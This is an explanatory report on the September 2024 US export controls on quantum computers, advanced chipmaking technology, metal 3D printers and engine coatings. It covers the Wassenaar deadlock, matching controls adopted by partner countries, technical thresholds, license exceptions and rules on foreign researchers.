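# The September 2024 US export controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology

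## Why did the United States act without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement?

On September 6, 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new export controls on quantum computers and their components, some tools and technology for making advanced chips, and 3D printers that make metal parts. BIS licenses exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A control on these items usually means that the exporter must get a government license before shipping. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added 18 entries to the US control list and revised nine others. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect immediately and invites public comment afterward.

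The United States usually controls items of this kind after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that maintains common lists of arms and dual-use items, has agreed to list them, but this time the group had not agreed. BIS had gone outside Wassenaar before, for instance with its October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 it added a standing framework for plurilateral controls, which several states adopt through matching national rules without the consent of a whole multilateral body. The license requirement was also unusually broad. As the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing*, it applied even to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, though a new license exception lifts this requirement for trade with countries that have equivalent controls.

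### How an item gets onto a control list

Wassenaar began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War committee through which Western states restricted sales to the Eastern bloc. The new group had a different purpose, as Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a review of 2023 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Its members, which include Russia, try to prevent destabilizing build-ups of arms and dual-use technology in general and do not aim their control lists at particular adversaries.

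According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview *Wassenaar Arrangement*, experts from the member states discuss changes to the lists, and a plenary, normally held in Vienna around the start of December, decides on them. The decision binds governments politically but not legally, so each state then has to write the change into its own law. Canada's government told exporters in its *Order Amending the Export Control List* (Canada Gazette, 2021) that commitments in the international regimes mainly determine what Canada controls. The European Commission likewise amended the EU's dual-use list to include changes the regimes agreed in 2023.

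Because of this shared origin, many entries have the same number in the American and European lists. For example, 3A001 covers electronic items in both. In the United States, such a number is called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 4A906, the new American entry for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment and components. A first digit of 3 means electronics, and 2 means materials processing. The letter B means test and production equipment, C materials, D software, and E technology, which is the know-how for developing or producing something. The last three digits indicate, among other things, where the control comes from.

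Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one objecting state can keep an item off the common list, but it cannot stop another member from imposing its own export controls on that item. NTI's overview reports the consensus rule but also describes Wassenaar as free of the veto that COCOM members held over list revisions, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The sensible reading is that each government decides its own controls, while changes to the common list need every member's agreement.

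### What Russia blocked, and how outsiders know

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agreed on some new controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year, by NTI's account, they adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion. In November 2023 they added equipment used to produce certain electronic components and revised entries on high-performance electronics, sonar and optical sensors, among others. But they could not agree on a set of emerging technologies that they had been discussing for several years, Brockmann and Héau report. Later accounts can suggest that all updates stopped. For example, *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that Russia had used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since the invasion.

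Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, and neither the text of the failed proposals nor the objections to them are public. On quantum technology, Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly" blocked American proposals, citing a public conversation with Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS. Estevez was well placed to know, but he spoke for one side of the dispute. On chipmaking equipment, the evidence from the time is a forecast by the Dutch trade minister, whose government planned to propose its own national controls to the group. The minister thought consensus unlikely and warned that Russia might block it. The evidence on metal printers is later and more general. Hogan Lovells describes the items that the EU added on its own authority in 2025, including printers, as blocked at the multilateral level.

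Russia's conduct elsewhere makes these reports easy to believe. According to Brockmann and Héau, it prevented consensus on key decisions, including the choice of chairs, in the three export control regimes to which it belongs. They also cite the speed of technological change, which can leave a control text partly outdated before the members agree on it. Some American officials and commentators wanted to replace Wassenaar or supplement it with a new regime, but governments took the more modest course of writing matching entries into their national lists.

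### Partner governments moved first

EU export controls rested exclusively on the multilateral regimes until the current EU dual-use regulation took effect in 2021, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists*. Article 9 of that regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Once the Commission has published such a national list, Article 10 lets other member states require licenses based on it, according to the University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*.

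Spain was the first to use Article 9 for quantum computers, more than fifteen months before the American rule. The Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo's *Orden ICT/534/2023, de 26 de mayo* (2023), published on May 31, 2023, mostly updates Spain's list of military goods, and quantum computers appear at the end. The ministry said that the added items were outside the multilateral regimes and that the European Commission and Council had identified them as especially relevant. It had put the draft online for seven working days in March and skipped the earlier stage of public consultation, saying the order would have no significant economic impact. The Netherlands followed in June 2023 with a national list for chipmaking machines.

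France acted next. The Ministère de l’Économie's *Arrêté du 2 février 2024 relatif aux exportations vers les pays tiers* (2024) covers quantum computers, chips that work at very low temperatures, certain etching tools and electron microscopes, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. Exporters needed authorization starting March 1, 2024, according to *France expands export controls in quantum and semiconductor sectors*, a notice to Finnish companies from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Britain's statutory instrument 2024/346, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, covers more items, including cryogenic coolers, purified silicon and germanium, and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Like the later American rule, it applies to every destination. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from the German research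 network DFN, dates the British controls to April 2024 and Germany's to July.

Canada approved its own order, SOR/2024-112, on May 31, 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters No. 1129* lists five new controls under Item 5506 of the Canadian list. The restrictions took effect on July 20, according to Blakes' *Canada imposes export controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductor technology*. In *Amendments to Canada's Export Control List*, the Canadian lawyers Horwitz, FitzGerald and Mesesan (2024) called the measures unilateral but aligned with similar controls that allies had in force or in development. They were writing about six weeks before BIS published its rule, and they counted the United States among those allies.

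Miller & Chevalier reported that, on the day it published its controls, BIS recognized Italy and the United Kingdom as having equivalent controls on most of the items, and Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as having them on some. Italy and Japan must therefore have satisfied BIS by early September 2024 that they had adopted such controls.

The Netherlands, an important supplier, did not yet have quantum controls when the United States published its own on September 6. That day, the Dutch government widened its licensing of chipmaking tools, as the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced. It published quantum controls on October 18, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), with effect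 from December 1. The minister noted that other EU countries had already taken similar steps and gave a level playing field as a reason for haste. The United States was therefore joining countries that had already begun to impose such controls. On the eve of publication, *The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing* (Hawkins, 2024) likewise presented the plan as a way to align Washington with its allies.

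### The same numbers everywhere, and little explanation

The Spanish, French and British entries for quantum computers use the same eight tiers, based on the number of physical qubits and the error rate. A physical qubit is a single two-level quantum system used for computing, before any error correction. The error rate is that of the C-NOT gate, the basic operation on two neighboring qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is controlled only if its error rate is one in 10,000 or less, while a machine with 2,000 or more is controlled whatever its error rate. The entries differ only slightly. The French and British texts say explicitly that the control excludes annealing machines, a separate type of quantum computer, while the corresponding Spanish note does not.

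France also used the same classification numbers seven months before BIS introduced them: 4A906 for quantum computers, 3E905 for gate-all-around technology and 3B903 for electron microscopes.

DFN complained in July 2024 that the identical wording pointed to secret talks beforehand. BIS soon confirmed that there had been talks, calling its controls "the product of extensive discussions with international partners". The shared text may have begun as a proposal that failed in Wassenaar. It resembles a regime entry, with technical notes and specially defined terms, and Estevez's remarks make the link plausible, but no government has published a draft that would confirm this.

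DFN also complained that governments had not validly justified the particular limits, which also cover machines too weak for practical use. It guessed that officials feared what current hardware might lead to. Governments did give general reasons. The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024), which accompanied a later Canadian order, warned that a sufficiently capable quantum computer may break the tools that protect national secrets and personal data, and that advanced chipmaking equipment could serve military systems. The Dutch minister wrote of a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications. DFN's complaint was still fair, because these reasons support controlling powerful quantum computers but do not explain why control should begin at 34 qubits.

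### The case BIS made

In the background section of the rule, BIS referred to "the relevant multilateral regime", which did not yet control the items, without naming Wassenaar or Russia. It argued that controls work best when the countries that supply a technology adopt them together, and it cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared multilateral controls the most effective kind. BIS said it aimed to harmonize American controls with those of "like-minded" countries, and it gave national security as the reason for doing so immediately.

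This argument has a gap, because Congress praised multilateral controls and BIS used that finding to support controls shared by a much smaller group. That is reasonable if the group includes most of the countries able to supply the items. If only the United States controlled an item, a foreign buyer could still order it from a French or British maker. Matching controls allow those governments to refuse the sale, but they do not restrict suppliers in countries that have not adopted them. In September 2024, the Netherlands had not yet adopted matching controls on quantum computers.

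The 2018 act also requires BIS, under section 1758, to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, as Miller & Chevalier summarize it. Under section 1758(c)(1), the United States must then seek to add those technologies to the relevant multilateral list, an obligation BIS acknowledged in the rule. The plurilateral control is therefore legally a step toward a Wassenaar listing, but the listing would still require the consensus that members had failed to reach before.

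The lack of agreement also changed the formal grounds for the control. BIS generally controls items related to conventional weapons for national security reasons alone, because a regime has unanimously agreed to list them. Here it added regional stability as a second ground and described that part of the control as unilateral. Miller & Chevalier warned that because of this addition, American companies working with the listed items may now have to notify the government committee that screens foreign investment, even when the investor's home country has equivalent controls.

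### A number range for partner controls

BIS wanted exporters to be able to tell the new entries from those that carry out a regime's decisions, because the new ones come with a worldwide license requirement and fewer license exceptions. It therefore reorganized the last three digits of the ECCN:

| Last three digits | Origin or subject of the control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 001 and similar | Multilateral regimes | 3A001, electronic items |
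| 500 series | Firearms and spacecraft | 9A515, spacecraft |
| 900–979 | Controls matching those of partner countries | 4A906, quantum computers |
| 980–989 | Crime control and short supply | 3A980, voice print identification equipment |
| 990–999 | Unilateral US controls, such as those against terrorism | 3A991, lower-grade electronics |

BIS made exceptions to this numbering system for some etching tools and for masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography. It put the new controls on them inside 3B001, an existing multilateral entry, because it thought a separate number would confuse the public more. An exporter of chipmaking equipment therefore has to check the subparagraph to learn which kind of control applies. The EU also uses different numbers from the United States. In 2025 it created a 500 series for items controlled without multilateral agreement, so a quantum computer that is 4A906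 in the United States is 4A506 in the EU.

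## Which items are controlled, and where are the lines drawn?

Most entries in the 2024 rule specify technical limits. An item outside the limits needs no license under that entry, though another entry on the US list may still cover it.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer works by applying operations, called gates, to its qubits, and each gate has some chance of going wrong. The C-NOT gate flips one qubit depending on the state of another. In entry 4A906, BIS combined the number of physical qubits with the average C-NOT error between neighboring qubits, using the same eight tiers that Spain, France and Britain had already adopted:

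| Physical qubits | The control applies if the C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 10⁻⁴ or less (1 in 10,000) |
| 100–199 | 10⁻³ or less (1 in 1,000) |
| 200–349 | 2 × 10⁻³ or less |
| 350–499 | 3 × 10⁻³ or less |
| 500–699 | 4 × 10⁻³ or less |
| 700–1,099 | 5 × 10⁻³ or less |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 × 10⁻³ or less |
| 2,000 or more | any value |

If errors are independent, a program with 1,000 two-qubit gates runs without error about 37% of the time when the error rate per gate is 10⁻³, and about 90% of the time when it is 10⁻⁴. A lower error rate means a better machine, so the control applies to machines with error rates at or below the limit.

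A 98-qubit computer with an error of 8 × 10⁻⁴ is not controlled, because the control covers computers in its tier only if their error is 10⁻⁴ or less. A 100-qubit computer with the same error needs a license, because the limit rises tenfold to 10⁻³ at 100 qubits. From there up to 1,999 qubits, each step at most doubles the limit.

BIS counts only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". A qubit is fully controlled if the machine can calibrate it, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read it out. Qubits are connected if two-qubit gates are possible between any pair of working qubits, even if the pair isn't directly linked, so a chip that links each qubit only to its neighbors can still qualify. A qubit is working if it performs general-purpose quantum computation to the accuracy in the system's own specifications, so the definition sets no fixed minimum accuracy.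 A chip with 105 qubits, seven of which don't work, counts as having 98.

The entry covers machines that compute with gates or by measuring qubits one after another. It also covers light-based computers that create their qubits during a calculation and then discard them. Annealing machines, which search for the lowest-energy state of a system, are exempt at any size.

BIS explained that it used both the number of qubits and the error rate because the first reflects progress in engineering and the second reflects quality. A machine with hundreds or thousands of qubits requires advances in the processor, the controls and the readout, but a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits. The error limit rises with the number of qubits because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct or reduce them. Error correction combines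 many physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit, so a machine with more qubits has more redundancy available.

According to BIS, the tolerable error levels off at about 10⁻² (1%) once a machine has around 2,000 qubits. But the top tier has no error limit, so a 2,000-qubit machine with an error of 3% needs a license, even though that error is three times the level BIS called tolerable. Perhaps BIS considered building a machine of that size enough of an achievement to control regardless of error, but it did not say so.

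### Applying the table to real machines

A published qubit count puts a machine in a tier, but whether the control covers it usually also depends on its error. IBM's Condor processor, announced in December 2023, has 1,121 qubits. If at least 1,100 of them meet BIS's definitions, a computer built around it needs a license when its error is 6 × 10⁻³ or less. The Chinese processor Zuchongzhi 3.2, which a university team described in December 2025, has 107 qubits, according to the website PostQuantum. An American machine of that size would need a license if its error were 10⁻³ or less. If eight of its qubits failed, leaving 99, it would need a license only if its error were 10⁻⁴ or less.

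PostQuantum also reports that the Chinese team corrected errors "below the surface code threshold". The surface code is a common error-correction scheme, and below its threshold, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. Physicists usually put that threshold near a 1% error rate, ten times the limit 4A906 sets for a 107-qubit machine. A computer can therefore reach one of the main milestones in error correction and still fall outside 4A906.

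Companies may advertise a different error rate from the one the rule uses, such as a median, the error of their best pair of qubits, or the error of a two-qubit gate other than C-NOT. Suppose that on a 120-qubit machine 90% of neighboring pairs have an error of 8 × 10⁻⁴ and the rest have 5 × 10⁻³. The median is 8 × 10⁻⁴, which would be low enough to trigger the control, but the rule uses the average, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻³, so the control does not apply.

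Entry 4A906 also covers parts specially designed for a computer within these tiers, including qubit chips, traps that hold charged atoms, and devices that calibrate, manipulate or measure qubits. Entries 4D906 and 4E906 cover software and technology for developing or producing those parts. Neither covers the programs that customers run on a finished quantum computer.

### Equipment and materials for building them

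Many quantum computers work only near absolute zero. BIS noted that superconducting processors typically need a temperature of 0.02 kelvin or less, and some other designs need less than 0.2 kelvin. Entry 3A904 covers refrigerators that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. (Some plain-text copies of the rule mistakenly show 600 milliwatts.) It also covers certain cryocoolers, which can provide the first stage of cooling in such a system.

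BIS based the refrigerator limit on the systems then on sale. Basic researchers tend to use the weaker ones, while developers of larger quantum computers typically use the most powerful, but BIS conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut".

Wiring is another obstacle to building larger machines. Conventional control chips stop working below about −40 °C, so engineers place them away from the coldest parts and run cables to the qubits. As the number of qubits grows, the cables slow the system and limit further expansion. Chips that work at extremely low temperatures can sit inside the refrigerator instead, and entry 3A901 covers those designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or colder.

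The same entry covers parametric amplifiers, which boost the very weak signals from qubits. It applies to those designed to work below 1 kelvin, at frequencies from 2 to 15 gigahertz, with almost no added noise (a noise figure below 0.015 decibels).

Developers also need to test many devices at very low temperatures. A cryogenic wafer prober speeds up this traditionally slow work by measuring devices while they are still on the wafer, the disc of material on which chips are made. Entry 3B904 covers probers that work at 4.5 kelvin or below and take wafers at least 100 millimeters across.

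Three further entries, 3C907 to 3C909, cover unusually pure silicon and germanium. Some quantum computers store information in the spin of an electron, a magnetic property that nearby atomic nuclei can disturb if they also have spin. Certain isotopes, such as silicon-28, have no nuclear spin. The control applies when isotopes that do have it make up less than 0.08% of the silicon or germanium, whether the material is a layer on a wafer, a chemical compound or a solid block. BIS expected this limit to be easy to check because sellers normally supply certificates of isotopic content.

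None of these entries depends on the eight tiers. A refrigerator above the limit needs a license even if the buyer wants to cool a 20-qubit computer or run a physics experiment with no qubits. BIS did not know how common such uses were and asked companies whether they developed or used any of the items for purposes other than quantum computing.

### Advanced chips

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In the FinFET, the previous leading design, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives it tighter control over the current.

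Entry 3E905 covers the know-how for developing or producing GAAFETs in a chip factory, including "process recipes", the settings for a manufacturing step. The entry does not cover the layout of a chip, the software for designing one, or the know-how for maintaining tools. It also excludes the vertical transistors in 3D NAND, a type of memory that stacks its cells in layers. A company can therefore send a chip design to a foreign factory without a license under 3E905, but a factory needs a license or an exemption to share its recipes abroad.

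Two of the controls on tools concern dry etching, which removes material with gases or plasma. To make a GAAFET, manufacturers stack thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium from the side, leaving strips of silicon for the gate to wrap around. Because the silicon must stay intact, one of the two controls covers equipment that can etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

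The other control covers tools that etch straight down and have a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately adjustable heating or cooling elements. BIS acknowledged that manufacturers also use such tools to make FinFETs, so this control affects more than the newest transistor design.

The rule also covers masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. A mask carries the pattern that the lithography machine transfers to the wafer. The US control list already included the blanks used to make these masks.

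The last two entries are meant to hinder the copying of chips. Entry 3B903 covers scanning electron microscopes that can photograph a chip in many precisely aligned images, each with more than 200 million pixels. Entry 3D907 covers software that turns such images back into a layout file or a circuit diagram. The microscope entry exempts models that accept the standard wafer carriers used in chip factories, which spares ordinary production equipment. BIS said these controls would protect innovation in the United States and other supplier countries, a reason that has as much to do with trade secrets as with weapons.

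### Metal printers and engine coatings

Entry 2B910 covers only printers that melt metal with a laser, electron beam or electric arc in a vacuum or inert gas, monitor the process with sensors, and correct it automatically during the build. BIS said that manufacturers already print metal parts for aircraft and missiles, and that more precise machines would make new military capabilities possible. Entry 2E903 covers technology for coatings that protect ceramic composites from corrosion above 1,100 °C. Makers of jet engines and hypersonic vehicles value these composites because they are lighter than nickel alloys and withstand more heat.

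### How much of the rule is about AI?

BIS mentioned AI as a reason only for the control on GAAFET technology. It said chips with these transistors use less power and therefore enable "faster and more robust artificial intelligence and other military and commercial applications". It also expected the chips to withstand radiation better.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* describes the whole rule as "largely aimed" at stopping China and other adversaries from advancing in AI, because the technologies are crucial for high-performance computing. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, keeps to BIS's stated aim of harmonizing controls.

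The AI explanation fits the chip entries well, since gate-all-around know-how, etching tools and extreme ultraviolet masks all help to make the most advanced processors. But engine coatings and metal printers have little to do with computing power for AI, and BIS justified the quantum entries by the technical progress they represent. The controls as a whole are more plausibly aimed at China than at AI, since BIS presumes that it will deny licenses to export any of these items to China. Hawkins likewise described the allies' aim as holding back China and other adversaries in general.

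### Are the quantum thresholds premature or badly placed?

The quantum limits had drawn criticism before the United States adopted them. *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*, a New Scientist article, called them seemingly pointless because even the best publicly known machines were too small and too error-prone to break encryption. *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*, a Tom's Hardware article, reported that Britain cited national security and would not elaborate. It also wrongly described the limits as covering machines above a certain error rate. They cover machines at or below it, so a 34-qubit computer with an error rate of one in 1,000 is not controlled.

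Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of the quantum computer company IonQ, told New Scientist that he had "no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers". He guessed that the 34-qubit limit might mark the point where ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one, but objected that being hard to simulate does not make a machine useful.

The memory needed for simulation does not support that explanation very well. An exact simulation of n qubits must store 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes each, 34 qubits take about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Each added qubit doubles the memory needed, which reaches about 18 million gigabytes at 50 qubits. A limit based on what computers cannot simulate would therefore be well above 34 qubits.

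BIS gave a different reason in September 2024. It had determined that a coming generation of machines would reach 34 or more qubits at the specified error rates, and that machines this sophisticated warranted control. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that current machines cannot break codes, because BIS was trying to control the engineering that leads to more powerful machines. Like the reasons other governments gave, it does not explain the choice of 34. BIS also did not explain the tenfold jump at 100 qubits, which is hard to reconcile with its account of error tolerance rising as machines grow.

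Whether the controls came too early depends partly on how much they hinder researchers. Before the rule appeared, the national security site Lawfare recounted that the Commerce Department had proposed an entry for quantum computers in 2021 but held it back, reportedly because of problems coordinating between agencies and fears of derailing progress. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) also warns that export controls may limit access to critical quantum components, software and know-how. This concern applies at least as much to refrigerators and amplifiers, which many laboratories need, as to finished computers.

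Others thought the American rule had largely avoided the problem. Kate Timmerman, head of the Chicago Quantum Exchange, said officials had deliberately written it so that it would not inhibit research in the United States or joint work with foreign researchers, according to *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024). She added that companies could plan better now that they knew the limits. Carl Williams, a quantum consultant and former government scientist, welcomed the alignment with partner countries but told Zhang that the reporting duties would be a heavy burden for small companies.

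The fixed numbers may cause more trouble as hardware improves. A machine that counted as highly sophisticated in 2024 may become an ordinary commercial product, and the limits do not rise automatically. BIS could amend the table, but if it acted alone, the US entry would no longer match those of partner countries.

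## Who needs a license, and how does the exception for partner countries work?

The main exception to the worldwide license requirement is License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which covers exports to countries that control the same item themselves. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license, and approval depends mostly on the item's destination.

### From the license requirement to the decision

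American controls on dual-use items usually exempt close allies. *Part 742* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets two standard levels of national security control. One applies everywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the other everywhere except Country Group A:1, which contains most Wassenaar members. The 2024 rule has no such exemption. It also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. A German laboratory therefore needs BIS's permission to sell its American-made refrigerator to a Swiss laboratory if the refrigerator is powerful enough to be controlled.

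An exporter does not have to apply to use License Exception IEC. It checks that BIS has listed the destination for that item, cites the exception in its export filing and keeps records of the shipment. Under BIS's *Part 740*, which contains the rules on exceptions, an exporter that uses one certifies that the shipment meets all the conditions. BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice. Exceptions also don't cover every buyer. For example, no exception is available if a party to the deal is on the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

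BIS ruled out nearly all other exceptions for these items, leaving parts of four:

- **TMP** lets exporters send items abroad temporarily for inspection, testing or repair, and lets traveling staff take technology with them.
- **RPL** covers servicing and replacement parts.
- **GOV** covers supplies to US government agencies.
- **TSU** covers basic operating software and instructions, as well as bug fixes.

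The most important license exception the rule leaves out is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which normally lets exporters ship many controlled items without a license to the partner countries in Country Group A:5. Without STA, exporters have no general way to ship an item without a license to a close partner that BIS has not listed for that item.

An exporter with no exception to use must apply for a license. BIS reviews the application according to the destination:

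| Destination | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Country Group A:1, most Wassenaar members | Presumption of approval |
| Country Groups A:5 and A:6, other partners such as Taiwan, Israel and Singapore | Presumption of approval |
| Country Groups D:1 and D:5, countries of national security concern or under a US arms embargo, such as China | Presumption of denial |
| All others, such as Brazil | Case by case |

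In a case-by-case review, BIS considers whether the shipment could add to the military potential of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilize the region it is sent to.

BIS's introduction to the 2024 rule mentions a presumption of approval only for A:1, but the regulation itself also covers A:5 and A:6, and the January 2026 text still includes them. The difference matters most for Taiwan, Israel and Singapore, which are outside Wassenaar and would face case-by-case review if the presumption covered only A:1.

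Even with a presumption of approval, the exporter has to file an application and wait for an answer. BIS expected the rule to produce about 800 additional submissions and estimated that a license application would take roughly half an hour. That estimate presumably leaves out the harder work of deciding whether an item meets the technical limits. Companies exporting quantum items to A:1 countries had until November 5, 2024 to comply, which gave them time to apply for licenses or set up internal procedures. The controls on chipmaking and 3D printing had no such delay.

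BIS (2026) has since added the United Arab Emirates to Country Group A:5, citing a close military and commercial partnership. The country had been in neither D:1 nor D:5, so BIS reviewed license applications for exports there case by case. If BIS has kept its January 2026 review policy, such applications now have a presumption of approval.

### Equivalent controls, one item at a time

For License Exception IEC, BIS compares a country's controls with its own item by item. A country qualifies for an item if its technical limits "substantially align" with the American ones. BIS publishes the results in a document called the IEC table. The first version in effect was BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), dated September 5. By the version of November 1, BIS had added four countries or widened their eligibility:

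| Item | Eligible from September 6, 2024 | Added September 17 | Added November 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Denmark, Finland, Japan | Norway |
| Gate-all-around technology (3E905) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Denmark, Finland, Japan | Norway |
| Etching tools (parts of 3B001) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom | Denmark, Finland | Norway |
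| Refrigerators (3A904) | Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Finland | Norway |
| Purified silicon and germanium (3C907 to 3C909) | Italy, United Kingdom | Finland | Norway |
| Metal printers (2B910) | Italy, United Kingdom | Finland | Norway |

Italy and the United Kingdom were eligible for every controlled item from the start, and Finland and Norway later joined them. Other partners were eligible for only some items. An American company could ship a quantum computer to Japan without a license, but it needed a license to ship a refrigerator covered by 3A904 separately. Spain was eligible for quantum computers and some of the related technology, but not for 4D906, the software for developing or producing quantum computer parts.

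These gaps largely reflect differences in the partners' own export controls. BIS listed France for the items in France's February 2024 order, but not for refrigerators, purified silicon or metal printers. A government can get license-free trade in the remaining items by controlling them too, although the presumption of approval makes this less urgent for close partners.

The item-by-item method makes the table harder to use, and BIS has made mistakes in it. The November version has rows for software used to develop or produce etching tools. In those rows, BIS limited Japan's eligibility to cryogenic chips and electron microscopes, which the rows do not cover. The September 5 version had limited it to etching tools. An exporter cannot tell from the literal wording of the November version whether it may send etching software to Japan without a license.

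### Which version of the table counts?

The first version of the table was approved on August 27, 2024. The September 5 version changed only the dates and a misspelling. On September 17, BIS added Denmark and Finland and widened Japan's eligibility, which had covered only etching tools and their software. BIS explained in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a rule published on October 16, that it made these changes to match the controls these countries had put into effect. BIS estimated that the change would reduce submissions by about 50.

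Norway followed on November 1. By December 2, the table also included the Netherlands, whose quantum controls had taken effect the day before, as well as New Zealand and Slovenia. Japan was still eligible for quantum computers but not for the controlled refrigerators. South Korea and Taiwan were not in the table.

It is unclear whether the later additions have legal effect. The regulation incorporates a version of the table with a specific date, rather than whichever version is latest on BIS's website, and BIS issued the October 2024 rule to change that date to September 17. In December 2025, BIS's text of the regulation still cited the September 17 version, which did not include Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand or Slovenia.

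BIS clearly intended the newer versions to count, because it had announced that it would revise the table on its website as more countries adopted controls. But an exporter using the exception for one of those four countries would be relying on a list that the regulation had not formally adopted. A prudent exporter would compare the current table's date with the one cited in the regulation, and ask BIS if they differ.

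### Gate-all-around technology for South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan make chips with gate-all-around transistors, so their absence from the table could have disrupted work with American companies. BIS addressed this with three general licenses in General Order No. 6. A general license authorizes a class of transactions, so companies don't have to apply for each one.

One of the three licenses lets companies send 3E905 technology to users in A:5 or A:6 countries if it supports development or production that began on or before September 6, 2024. South Korea is in A:5 and Taiwan is in A:6, so the license covers existing work in both. BIS said it wanted to preserve "ongoing collaboration with established partners in allied countries" and avoid disrupting the supply chain.

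It is less clear whether the general license for work abroad covers new work. If a Taiwanese factory was already producing one generation of these chips in September 2024 and starts developing another in 2026, the new generation could count as either a continuation of the earlier development or a new project. BIS included "future advancements or versions" of the same technology in the general license for existing employees but left those words out of the license for work abroad. A cautious company would therefore apply for an individual license for the new generation, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval.

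The license also has conditions:

- **Reports:** Companies must describe the technology, name everyone involved in the collaboration and identify the final product if they know it. After a first report in November 2024, BIS requires a report by February 1 for each calendar year.
- **Prohibited users:** The license does not override restrictions on companies that appear on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List.
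- **Foreign direction:** Companies cannot use the license to develop or produce certain items at the direction of a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:1 or D:5 country.

A company working with a partner in Japan has a simpler option, because Japan has been eligible for 3E905 under License Exception IEC since September 17, 2024, and that exception does not depend on when the work began.

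### Foreign researchers and employees

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own laboratory, the EAR treat this as an export to China, even though nothing has left the country. This is known as a deemed export. A similar release abroad to a national of a third country is a deemed reexport. For these controls, BIS determines the person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

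Applied strictly, the worldwide license requirement would have covered nearly every foreign specialist working on the listed technologies. BIS narrowed it in several ways, with different results for each technology:

| Technology or software for | Person from D:1 or D:5, employed by September 6, 2024 | Person from D:1 or D:5, hired later | Person from another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum items | No individual license | No individual license, but the employer reports | No license |
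| Gate-all-around transistors | No individual license, but the employer reports | License | No license |
| Metal printers, extreme ultraviolet masks, and the imaging and copying of chips | No license | License | No license |
| Engine coatings | No license | License | License if hired after September 6, 2024 |
| The two types of etching tool | No license | No license | No license |

The second column reflects what BIS calls grandfather clauses, which protect people who already had jobs when the rule took effect. They cover future versions of the same technology, so an engineer does not lose access when the employer improves a design. The clauses exclude people on BIS's lists of prohibited parties. For gate-all-around technology, employees from D:1 and D:5 countries can keep their access only under a general license that requires reports.

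BIS would presumably treat a license application for a newly hired Chinese engineer working on gate-all-around technology like any other export to China, with a presumption of denial. The rules are strictest for engine coatings because BIS left them out of the exclusion for people from other countries. A newly hired French engineer would need a license to work with the controlled coating technology, since France was not eligible for it under License Exception IEC, but a British engineer could probably use that exception.

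BIS kept a complete exclusion for etching tools that it had introduced in October 2023. That exclusion no longer appears in BIS's January 2026 copy of the national security section, although BIS did not announce a decision to end it when it corrected the section in December 2024. The omission may be an editing mistake, but a company that relies on the exclusion should check whether it still applies.

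### Why BIS let people from China work on quantum technology

BIS would normally refuse to let an American company send its controlled quantum know-how to a laboratory in China. But one of the general licenses in General Order No. 6 lets the company share that know-how in the United States with a Chinese physicist it employs, regardless of when the physicist was hired, as long as the physicist isn't on one of BIS's lists of prohibited parties.

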